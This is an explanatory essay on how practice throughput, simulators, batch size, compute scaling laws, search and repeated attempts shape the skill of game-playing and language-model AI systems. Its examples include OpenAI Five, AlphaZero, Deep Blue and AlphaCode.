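OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of the wins, the human players abandoned the game, often because they were losing but sometimes before play had properly started. It won 99% of the other 4,117 games. The public games are stronger evidence of its skill than the two against OG, because 3,193 teams had the chance to look for weaknesses.

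The contest used a restricted version of Dota. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the organisers banned a few items that let one player control several units. The system followed hand-written rules when buying items. It also received the state of the game as a list of numbers, so it could take in at once what a person has to click around to see. OpenAI says that drawing the picture for every practice game would have multiplied the computing needed for the project many times. The system's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the typical human figure of 250.

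The researchers also tried training with up to 25 heroes. After several weeks, the system played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match. So the evidence supports the claim that OpenAI Five overtook the best human team at a restricted version of Dota, but not that it would have beaten them with all 117 heroes.

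The ten months also overstate how long the final method needs. Dota's developer, Valve, changes the game about every two weeks, and OpenAI kept changing the network and the information it received. The researchers made more than 20 major changes without starting again, using methods that let them enlarge the network without losing the skill it had learned. They then trained a new system from scratch with the final design. The new system trained for two months with about a fifth of the computation, and beat the original in more than 98% of games. Two months is therefore the better estimate of training-run time, and the rest of the ten months was mostly spent finding the right design.

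OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to avoid settling on a strategy that worked only against itself. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II at around the same time, instead trained as a league of different agents, some of which practised beating particular rivals. Its training also used statistics from human games, so it relied on more than the rules and copies of itself. Berner and colleagues describe AlphaStar's play as professional-level, a weaker claim than they make for OpenAI Five.

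The table compares the practice rates of these systems. The last three columns are estimates based on 80 moves per game of chess, 150 per game of Go and 45 minutes per game of Dota.

| System and game | Active training time | Time per game | Games a second | Games at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 3.2 seconds | 1,360 | 4,300 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 30 seconds | 170 | 5,100 |
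| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 1 minute | 19 | 1,100 |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | 180 days | 90 minutes | 34 | 180,000 |

OpenAI Five completed more games per second than AlphaGo Zero because it ran about 160 times as many at once, even though each game took about 90 times as long.

### Faster simulators

OpenAI Five's games ran on ordinary processors and its network ran on graphics chips, so data had to travel between them at every step. In the following years, researchers began running the simulator on the graphics chip too. A graphics chip can do the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once, so it can advance thousands of copies of a simulated world together. The results stay in the chip's memory, where the network can use them directly.

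Isaac Gym, which the chip maker Nvidia released in 2021, works this way. Nikita Rudin and colleagues used it to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on a single graphics chip. In 2025, researchers at Apple described Gigaflow, a simulator that produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics chips.

That is about 1,000 years a day, four times OpenAI Five's rate, on far less hardware. The comparison somewhat overstates Gigaflow's advantage, because it counts each simulated car's time separately, while OpenAI's figure counts a game with ten heroes once. Simulated driving also has far fewer rules than Dota. Graphics chips work best when every copy needs the same calculation at the same time, as in simple physics. Programs like Dota are much harder to speed up this way because they have many special cases that apply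 to only a few copies at a time.

Simulation on ordinary processors has also become faster when the software avoids unnecessary work. Truong and colleagues made PlayTrain's browser games run 117 times faster by removing the browser. Each game also writes its picture directly into memory that the training program reads, which avoids copying it between programs.

In 2026, PlayTrain trained the algorithm IMPALA at an average of 1.07 million steps a second on one machine with 92 processor cores and four graphics chips. Each second of training produced about five hours of play at 60 frames a second. At that rate, the 924 hours of experience that DQN had on each Atari game in 2015 would take about three minutes to produce.

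OpenAI Five's entire system processed about 700,000 steps of Dota a second. A single machine can now exceed that rate in small games, though a step of Dota takes far more computation than a step of a game with a 64-by-64-pixel screen.

These speeds depend heavily on the choice of learner. With a larger network, IMPALA's speed fell to 350,000 steps a second and hardly varied between games, because updating the network had become the slowest part. PPO, which used a different set-up, ran at 185,000 steps a second with the small network and 68,000 with the larger one. When PlayTrain ran its copies of Atari games without any training, they were about 21 times as fast as the standard Atari software. With IMPALA training on them, the advantage was less than 6 times, because the learner couldn't process steps as fast as the games could produce them.

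### What a simulator has to provide

A simulator needs to follow the rules of the task exactly, or closely enough that skills learned in it still work outside it. Board games are ideal because a short program can contain all the rules. AlphaZero used the rules to work out which position follows each move, whether the game had ended and who had won. Its tree search also needed the simulator to explore many possible futures from the same position. OpenAI Five didn't use search, so its simulator only had to play each game forward.

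OpenAI's system practiced Dota in the same game it would play against people, so it needed no separate simulator. But for a simulator to stay exact, it has to be updated whenever the task changes. OpenAI moved its system to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. Practice on the old version would have taught the system rules that no longer applied.

New trials also have to start quickly. A program can return a chessboard to its opening position instantly, and OpenAI packaged Dota so that one machine could run and restart many separate games. PlayTrain starts each attempt from a number called a seed, which determines details such as the layout of the level. Changing the seed gives the learner a new level, and reusing it recreates the same level exactly. The software checks this by feeding the same actions to two copies of a game and requiring both to produce identical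 pictures.

Varying how each trial starts can matter as much as running trials quickly. OpenAI's first Dota agent, which played a one-against-one version of the game in 2017, could at first beat scripted opponents but not people, because millions of nearly identical practice games had not prepared it for opponents who played differently. It began beating people after the researchers varied the characters' strength, speed and starting level during practice.

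Finally, the simulator has to score each trial automatically. The 5,000 chips playing chess needed no human judge, because the rules determine who wins. If a person had to spend one minute judging each of the 1,360 games played every second, the project would need more than 80,000 judges working at all times.

An AI system can in principle learn from only the score at the end of a game, but that score gives it little information about which of its 20,000 actions in a game of Dota helped. OpenAI's researchers therefore used their knowledge of the game to add smaller rewards for things like collecting gold, damaging buildings and staying alive. When they trained the one-against-one agent on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly and reached only the level of semi-professional players. In a small test of the five-player game, also without the extra rewards, the system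 learned to beat OpenAI's scripted opponent consistently but needed much more practice.

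## How much speed and skill extra practice buys

Ten times as much throughput rarely makes a machine learn ten times as fast. A neural network learns through a long series of updates. Running more copies in parallel makes each update more accurate, but the updates still have to happen one after another, because each starts from the result of the one before. Extra practice also adds less and less skill. In most of the games researchers have measured, playing strength rises with the logarithm of the computation used in training, so each equal gain in rating takes several times as much computation as the last.

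### Why parallel practice stops saving time

To make an update, the training program collects a batch of practice examples and works out which small changes to the network would have improved the result of each one. It then applies the average of those changes. A single example is unreliable, since a player can make a good move in a game and still lose. Averaging over more examples cancels out more of this noise, so the program can safely change the network more in each update.

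Doubling a small batch makes each update nearly twice as useful, but doubling barely helps once the batch is so large that two separate batches would give almost the same average.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, express this as a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, that a network needs to reach a given level of skill:

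(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest updates that could be enough with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that could be enough with tiny ones. The number of examples is the batch size B times the number of updates, so a little algebra gives:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

The critical batch size, B_crit, is the minimum number of examples (E_min) divided by the minimum number of updates (S_min). Training at this size takes twice the minimum of each. More parallel practice saves time almost in proportion when the batch size is well below B_crit, but mostly uses up examples when it is well above.

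Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 updates, its critical batch size is 8,000 examples, and the computer makes 1,000 updates a day whatever the batch size.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Training time | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 90 days | 90 million |
| 8,000 | 20,000 | 20 days | 160 million |
| 64,000 | 11,250 | 11.3 days | 720 million |
| 512,000 | 10,156 | 10.2 days | 5.2 billion |

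The first eightfold increase in parallel practice saves 70 days, the second about 9 and the third about 1. More hardware can't get the time below 10 days unless it also speeds up the updates. In the formula T = N / R, N now rises almost as fast as R.

### How large the critical batch size is

The derivation uses assumptions that McCandlish and colleagues call unfounded, such as that the program always takes a step of the best possible size. So they tested the formula by training networks on a range of tasks with many batch sizes, tuning the step size separately for each batch size. The formula fitted most of the results well, except in a few Atari games at very small batch sizes.

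The critical batch size varied enormously between tasks. Averaged over training, it was about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits and 15,000 for classifying photographs. It was between 400 and 8,000 frames for seven Atari games, and 3 million for the one-against-one version of Dota 2. The researchers didn't have the resources to measure it for the five-player version, but estimated that it was above 8 million.

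It also grows as the learner improves. In one-against-one Dota, it was only 50,000 frames at the start. A beginner makes the same obvious mistakes everywhere, so a small sample of its play is enough to show what to fix. Later, the remaining lessons are subtler and differ between situations.

A developer can estimate the critical batch size without training at every size, by measuring how noisy the examples are:

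noise scale = (sum of the variances of the suggested changes) / (squared length of their true average)

This ratio is large when the gradients from individual examples vary widely and their average is small. It usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of about ten, which is accurate enough to distinguish a task that can use a thousand parallel copies from one that can use a million.

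Harder tasks therefore tend to benefit from more parallel practice. Dota's noise scale was roughly a thousand times that of Atari, but McCandlish and colleagues say that learning Dota did not take so many more updates. They cautiously suggest that much of the extra computation for more powerful systems could also run in parallel. If so, the tasks that need the most practice are also the ones where throughput helps most. But this evidence comes mainly from comparing two kinds of video game, and the minimum number of updates may not stay manageable for every hard task.

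Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same growth in batch size over training when they let a program playing StarPilot, a simple shooting game, double its batch size whenever that helped. Their fitted formula gives a batch of about 1,400 steps after the first million steps of experience and about 117,000 after 200 million. A developer who has all the copies from the first day would therefore waste most of them early on.

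### OpenAI Five's tests

To test the effect of batch size, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI trained their Dota system with batches of about 123,000 timesteps (moments at which the system acts) and about 983,000. The larger batch needed eight times as much hardware to produce and process the data, and the system reached the same skill about 2.5 times as fast. The final design took two months to become superhuman with the larger batch, so it might have taken five with the smaller one.

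If the formula above applies here, a 2.5-fold gain from an eightfold increase implies a critical batch size of roughly 270,000 timesteps. Another eightfold increase would then have made training only about 1.2 times as fast. The implied critical batch size is close to the noise scale of 100,000 that McCandlish and colleagues measured at the start of training on the five-player game, and far below the average noise scale over a whole run.

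The difference matters because the test covered only about the first week of training, at an eighth of the final design's scale. Berner and colleagues note that the benefit of larger batches seemed to increase with skill, so five months is probably an underestimate. They also didn't retune the step size for each batch size, which may have reduced the larger batches' benefit.

Two other tests, also from early training, measured how much the quality of practice matters. In one, the researchers delayed the game data the system learned from. The system published a new version of its network after every 32 updates, or about once a minute, and learning slowed considerably when the data came from about eight versions earlier. A delay of a few minutes was enough to slow learning in a project that lasted months. The researchers aimed to train the final system only on games played by the current version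 or the one before it.

In the other test, the system learned from each piece of data more than once. Using the data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could stop the system from ever becoming competent. The network was probably fitting too closely to the repeated games.

This result depends on the algorithm. DQN learned well from replayed experience, but OpenAI Five used PPO, which needs fresh experience. A developer who uses PPO can't easily make up for a slow simulator by training more on the same games, and has to keep game-playing and training in sync as the system grows. Doubling the number of copies playing helps less if their games wait in a queue before training, because the experience is then less fresh.

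### How skill rises with computation

Researchers usually measure the gains from practice against training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run. Compute depends on both the amount of practice and the size of the neural network.

The cleanest measurements come from small board games, where researchers can train hundreds of systems with little compute and know what perfect play looks like. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the game Hex. Two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them and had the snapshots play each other about 700 million times.

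On every board, the best systems played no better than chance at very low compute. Beyond a certain point, their rating rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The pattern was regular enough that results on small boards predicted those on larger ones.

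Jones also found that a system with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He notes that if two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws also wins two-thirds of the time. Training might work a little like this, with more compute giving a player a larger stock of strategies to pick from, but Jones says that, given his evidence, the match may be a coincidence.

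Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained more than 2,000 agents. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but by only about 220 Elo per tenfold increase, less than half of what Jones found. The slope was the same for both games, even though a player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros could not explain why it differed from Jones's slope for Hex. The difference might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

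Most tasks don't have an opponent, and their scores can rise unevenly. In StarPilot, learning to aim and dodge takes a player to 5 or 10 points, and then a little more skill takes it to 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by measuring a system's performance as the least compute that any network of the same family needs to match its score. With this measure, performance depended smoothly on both the size of the network, M, and the number of steps of experience, E:

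performance^(−β) = (M₀ / M)^a + (E₀ / E)^b

Here β, a, b, M₀ and E₀ are constants fitted to each task. The first term reflects limited network size, and the second reflects limited practice. If the network is too small, the first term stays large however much the system practises, so extra throughput is wasted. If the system has had too little practice, a larger network helps only a little. For StarPilot's hard mode, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest one with about half as much practice. It would still need around 10,000 times as much experience as a person, though the person already knows how to recognise objects on a screen.

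The most recent study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), applies Elo ratings to single-player games. Two systems play the same 1,024 levels separately, and the higher score on each level counts as a win. With each tenfold increase in compute, ratings rose by about 241 Elo in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a more complex game in which the player has to fight enemies and find the way down to deeper levels.

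The table converts these slopes into chances of winning.

| Source and game | Elo gained from ten times the compute | Chance of beating a rival with half the compute | Chance of beating a rival with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Zheng and colleagues, StarPilot | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Craftax | 224 | 60% | 78% |

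Whether these returns are diminishing depends partly on the scale used to measure skill. Elo is logarithmic, so a slope of s Elo per tenfold increase in compute means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as compute to the power s / 400. For the last three rows of the table, the power is about 0.55 to 0.6, so doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 1.5. In Hex, the power is about 1.25, so the odds grow faster than compute and returns are increasing by that measure. But each equal step in rating still takes the same multiple of compute, and that multiple determines how long the next step takes.

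### Where the trend breaks down

Once a system plays perfectly, extra practice can't raise its rating. Neumann and Gros excluded their strongest agents from part of the analysis because they were within 10 Elo of a perfect player. Such a ceiling matters for overtaking people only if it lies near the top of the human range. It doesn't in Go, where AlphaGo Zero finished far above the best human players.

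A family of networks can also have its own limit on skill. In one-against-one Dota, Hilton and colleagues found that skill rose with the logarithm of compute at first but fell below the trend at high levels. They suspect the networks were approaching their maximum skill, but had too few results at those levels to be sure.

Larger networks can even play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents on checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Skill rose with network size up to a point, then fell. The agents hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play converge on a small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in training. The largest networks became better at judging those positions and worse at judging the early ones,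 where the important decisions are.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar oddity in Craftax. Systems first learn to fight, which is easy and earns points. They then learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and stop fighting because the first level doesn't require it. During this switch, the smaller of two networks overtook the larger one. It didn't need the extra capacity because it was replacing one skill with another, and it got more practice for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that laws of this kind probably don't exist for every environment.

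This trend is an imperfect guide to larger runs. When the researchers fitted it to small runs and used it to predict the result of a run with 100 times the compute of the largest of them, the prediction was about 80 Elo too high in both games. Increasing compute tenfold, from the second-largest budget to the largest, raised the rating by about 202 Elo in StarPilot and 98 in Craftax. The larger runs were at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers tried several network sizes at the smaller budget and only one at the larger. Even so, the gain in Craftax was less than half of what the trend implied.

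The Craftax run still reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result. It used 135 billion frames of practice, up from the earlier system's 4 billion, so 34 times as much practice went with 2.6 times the score. The study covers only one algorithm, A2C, and other methods may gain more or less from extra practice.

### How long each gain takes

If skill rises by s Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, then a system's rating is

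rating = a + s × log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute and a is a constant. When throughput and network size stay fixed, compute grows in proportion to training time, so the gain between two moments depends only on their ratio:

gain = s × log₁₀(later time / earlier time)

A system with a slope of 240 gains 240 Elo between day 1 and day 10, another 240 by day 100, and another 240 by day 1,000. Each gain of 240 takes ten times as long as the one before.

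The slope therefore has a large effect on how long a machine stays within the human range. Suppose the best player of a game is 720 Elo above a beginner, and a system reaches beginner level after one hour. With a slope of 240 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, the system needs 1,000 times as much compute to match the best player, which takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. With Jones's slope of 500, it needs only about 28 times as much and matches the best player the day after it starts. The measured slopes don't apply directly to chess or Go, because they come from other games and much smaller networks.

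Higher throughput shortens every stage by the same factor, as long as the batch stays well below its critical size. With ten times the throughput, the slower system would pass the beginner after six minutes and the best player after about four days. It would still spend almost all of its training inside the human range, but observers would see a much more abrupt change.

The calculation is optimistic for a single run because the straight line describes the best result for each budget, with a network of suitable size. Jones found that as one network trains for longer, its performance follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, so the developer has to keep moving to larger networks to stay on the line.

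With a larger compute budget, the best training run also has more sequential updates. According to the trends that Zheng and colleagues fitted, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a network that takes about 2.7 times as much computation per frame on about 3.7 times as many frames. The best batch size grows by a factor of only 2.5 in StarPilot and 1.8 in Craftax, so the run needs about 1.5 and 2 times as many updates, respectively. Even if ten times the hardware kept each update as fast as before, the larger run would still take 1.5 to 2 times as long. A developer could shorten the run with bigger batches, but the agent would end up somewhat less skilled.

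Progress looks different for a whole field whose compute grows exponentially. If the largest training runs use g times as much compute each year, the best rating rises every year by

yearly gain = s × log₁₀(g)

With a slope of 240 and budgets that quadruple each year, the gain is constant at about 145 Elo a year. The field crosses the 720-point range in five years, although each year's gain takes four times as much compute as the last. Better methods add to the pace. If researchers also halve the compute needed for any given level each year, the effect is the same as budgets growing eightfold a year, and the crossing takes about three years and four months.

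The steady pace depends entirely on growing budgets and improving methods. If both stalled, gaining another 240 Elo would require a run ten times as long, so a three-month run would have to last two and a half years.

So a straight line on a chart of yearly progress could mean that progress has become easy, but it is equally consistent with a field that has to multiply its spending every year to keep improving.

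### Feedback that arrives late

The amount of practice a learner needs also depends on the horizon length, which is the delay between an action and feedback on whether it was good. When the delay is long, the learner takes many other actions before the feedback arrives, and it has to work out which actions caused the result.

A long horizon can also delay updates. OpenAI Five made an update about every two seconds, or roughly 8 million over its 180 days of training. If it had waited to finish a two-hour game with its newest network before each update, the same number of updates would have taken about 1,800 years. It avoided this delay by learning from pieces of unfinished games.

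The system still had to learn to plan ahead. Its training gave less weight to later rewards, and a setting called the horizon determined how far ahead rewards counted. Berner and colleagues took a skilled version with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. It won more often as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. Thousands of actions can separate a decision from its result over that time, so with enough practice the method could learn which decisions led to a result even after very long delays.

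Hilton and colleagues measured the effect on practice in an artificial task where they could adjust the horizon precisely. A network had to name handwritten digits, and it earned a point at once for each correct answer. The researchers then made the training algorithm behave as if any recent answer might have earned the point, over a horizon of anywhere from 1 to 256 answers. The number of answers needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly in a straight line:

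practice needed = A + B × horizon

A is the practice the task would need if feedback were immediate, and B depends on how much confusion each extra step of delay adds. Both vary with the network and the target level of skill. Doubling the horizon makes little difference while A is much larger than the part that grows with the horizon, but it doubles the practice needed once that part dominates. The fit was poorer at the shortest horizons, where the practice needed fell slightly as the horizon grew, probably because of badly chosen training settings.

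The line follows from the noise in the updates. Crediting a point to the wrong answers makes the suggested changes noisier, and the learner can cancel out the noise with a proportionally larger batch. The extra practice can run in parallel, so a developer with enough copies could train the learner on a long-horizon task in about as many updates as on a short-horizon one. But copies don't make the feedback come sooner. If the result of a decision takes a month to appear and nothing earlier predicts it, a thousand copies will produce a thousand results after a month, all from the same version of the learner.

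Differences in horizon may explain much of the wide variation in how much practice tasks need. Hilton and colleagues found that, for the best use of compute, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on one-against-one Dota as on the digit task with immediate feedback. They suggest that the horizon can also lengthen during training, as the learner masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

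The researcher Ajeya Cotra used this idea in a 2020 estimate of how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world. She assumed that the data needed would grow in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which also covers how rare and noisy the feedback is. Hilton and colleagues' result supports proportional growth only once the horizon is long enough for A to be negligible, and they say it is unclear whether any realistic task meets that condition.

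Their digit task was also easier than most long tasks in that each digit was independent of the answers before it, so the network never had to find a sequence of actions that led to success. In a real task with a long horizon, a beginner may almost never succeed by chance, and more practice doesn't help if it produces no successes to learn from.

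## How search and repeated attempts raise performance at the time of use

Throughput also matters after training. A chess program can examine millions of positions before choosing a move, and a language model can write hundreds of answers for its user to choose from. In both cases, more computing power improves the results without further training. So a machine that would lose to a person on its first try can still win if it gets enough tries in the time the person needs for one.

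### Positions per second

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it averaged 126 million positions a second over the longer searches of the match, and that speeds close to the often-quoted 200 million were typical only of quiet positions. Twenty years later, according to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000.

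There are only rough estimates of human search speed. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional programs tens of millions. The machine figures correspond to about one second of search, while a grandmaster may think for minutes, so the human rate is probably a few positions per second at most.

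| Player | Positions a second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average |
| Stockfish, 2017 | 70 million |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 |
| Human grandmaster | a few |

Chess programs that search faster are not always stronger. Deep Blue only just beat Kasparov, whereas Stockfish, which searched about half as many positions per second, was hundreds of Elo points above any human player. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish while searching nearly 900 times fewer positions.

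### Why the slower searcher won

Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves in every position and wants to look ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Checking every sequence would mean examining 30^10 positions, or about 590 trillion. Conventional chess programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice, which at best reduces the number to about 50 million. A player who could reliably pick out the three moves worth considering in each position would need to examine only 3^10, or about 59,000.

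These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how AlphaZero could compete with Stockfish while examining so few positions. Its neural network picked out promising moves and predicted the game's result from the end of each line it searched, which reduced the need to search further. A program that searches this way may never examine the best move, so the method works only if the program's judgement is good.

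Campbell and colleagues at IBM had reached a similar conclusion after an earlier Deep Blue, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov in 1996. They decided that its search was good enough. For the rematch, they more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of their time on the part that judges positions, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 64 to 36 in their first match, which *Truth from Zero* (2017) points out is a lead of about 100 Elo. The match was an imperfect test, and critics objected that Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on every move, however easy or critical. DeepMind then ran a longer match in which each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of only about 52 Elo because so many games between strong chess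 programs end in draws.

DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less thinking time than Stockfish. According to chess24, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, but lost with a thirtieth. Since it already searched about 1,000 times fewer positions a second, its better judgement made up for searching between 10,000 and 30,000 times fewer positions.

AlphaZero didn't necessarily do less computing than Stockfish, because each position it searched needed a pass through a large neural network on specialised chips, while Stockfish needed only a much shorter calculation for each position on an ordinary processor. The two approaches have since merged. In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave it a neural network small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors, and in 2023 they removed its hand-written rules for evaluating positions. In late 2026 Stockfish was still the strongest chess program on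 ordinary processors.

### What more thinking time is worth

Chess programmers have measured the value of faster search since the 1980s. Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play versions of itself that searched to different depths. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply (one move by one side), and that each extra ply required about six times the speed. The paper describes this as close to 100 points per doubling of speed, but a sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so the gain is nearer 80 points per doubling.

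Hsu and colleagues used the figure to predict how fast a machine would have to be to match Kasparov. In 1989 their earlier machine, Deep Thought, searched 700,000 positions a second and was about 350 points weaker than him. They added 200 points because he could study its games beforehand. Making up 550 points would take about three more plies. Each ply requires about six times the speed, so the machine would have to search about 150 million positions a second (700,000 × 6³).

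Deep Blue won at 126 million positions per second. The forecast looks accurate, although a six-game match can't measure strength precisely, and the machine's evaluation of positions had improved along with its speed. There was reason to doubt the forecast at the time, because Belle's gains had tapered off beyond eight plies. If that had applied to every program, no realistic speed would have been enough. Later, faster machines did better than Belle's curve implied, perhaps because their builders had designed them for deep search.

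Gains per doubling did shrink eventually. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, one contributor worked out that the program Komodo gained about 90 Elo when its time went from 3 to 6 seconds a move, and about 70 when it went from 30 to 60. The thread also gives a formula for the trend:

gain from doubling = 100 × t^(−0.15)

Here t is the time per move in seconds on a modern processor core. At three minutes a move, a normal tournament pace, doubling the time would add only about 46 Elo. *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, reports a similar pattern for speed. Programmers had once expected 50 Elo from each doubling, but by then they expected about 30. More frequent draws at the top level account for part of the decline.

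Slowing a program down 900-fold halves its speed almost ten times. At 30 to 50 Elo per halving, its rating would fall by roughly 300 to 500 Elo. ChessBase's *The future is here* estimates that the same slowdown would make Stockfish search about eight moves less deeply. AlphaZero's judgement had to make up for a handicap of about that size before AlphaZero could outperform Stockfish. Good judgement also made extra thinking time more useful. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from it than Stockfish did.

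### Exchanging training for search

A developer who wants a stronger player can train it for longer or let it search more. Jones measured the exchange rate in his Hex experiments. He took players he had trained with a search of 64 positions a move and tested them with searches of between 1 and 512. To keep a player's strength constant, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much search. In symbols, strength stays the same along any line where

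training compute × (search compute)^0.85 = constant

Increasing search fifteenfold therefore added about 500 Elo, or roughly 130 Elo per doubling, which matches the gain from increasing training tenfold. Jones had expected search to be a much poorer substitute for training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

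The best mix of training and search depends on how often people will use the system, because the developer pays for training once and for search every time. Suppose training costs $1,000 and each use costs $1. A training run ten times as large adds $9,000 but cuts the cost of each use to about 7 cents, so it pays for itself after about 9,600 uses. More training is therefore cheaper for a system that answers millions of questions, while more search is cheaper for one very important question.

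Search can therefore make a level of skill available sooner. If the largest training budgets quadruple every year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Under Jones's trade-off between training and search, a developer could get that performance now by running fifteen times as much search, though only on as many tasks as the hardware can handle.

Training and search can replace each other only up to a point. A Hex player can't search fewer than one position, and each trained player's strength levelled off as its search grew. Jones's networks were tiny by today's standards, and the 0.85 figure was measured for only one game, on a 9 by 9 board.

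### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more computing on a problem is to attempt it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3 / p attempts. All 300 can run at once, so with enough hardware they take little longer than one.

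But the owner then has 300 answers, of which perhaps three are right. Picking one at random gives a 1% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. Repeated attempts bring their full benefit only with a verifier, which is a test or program that can check with little effort whether an attempt succeeded.

The verifier also has to be very accurate when success is rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and mistakenly accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

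p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 1% and f = 1%, that is about 50%, and more attempts don't change it because they add correct answers and convincing wrong ones in the same proportion.

When there is no verifier, the system usually takes a vote among its attempts and gives the most common answer. Voting works if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts and gives no single wrong answer on more than 10%, a vote among a few hundred attempts will almost always be correct. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues at Google raised a language model's score on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4% by taking a vote among 40 attempts.

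Voting among attempts can lower accuracy on hard problems. If the correct answer appears 1% of the time and one particular mistake appears 20% of the time, adding attempts makes the mistake more likely to win the vote. A verifier that reliably recognizes correct answers would find one among 300 attempts with 95% probability.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula overestimates how many problems in a set will be solved, because p differs from one problem to the next. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every problem has a 1% chance, in which case 300 attempts at each would solve 95% of them. It could also mean that the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, in which case 300 attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt.

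Real results lie in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts by the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software with tests that check each repair. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. When it made 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the faults. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

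After 250 attempts, 44% of the faults were still unfixed. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 18 attempts would have fixed about 95% of them. A fault with a 1% chance per attempt would have had a 92% chance of being fixed within 250 attempts, so most of the remaining faults must have had a chance well below 1%.

Across several tasks and models, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. They also fit it with a curve of this form:

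share solved = exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Fitting this curve to the two SWE-bench Lite figures gives a b of about 0.21, and the curve would reach 70% after 2,500 attempts. The first 249 extra attempts added 40 percentage points, and the next 2,250 would add 14. This extrapolates from only two points, but it shows how quickly the gains slow down. By 2025, leading models could fix most of the faults in a closely related test at the first attempt, so better training had replaced hundreds of attempts.

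### AlphaCode and AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), made far more attempts, writing up to a million programs for a single programming-contest problem. It ran them on the few examples in the problem statement, a weak verifier that eliminated about 99% of them. It then used a kind of vote among the programs that passed, grouping them by how they behaved on other inputs and submitting one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

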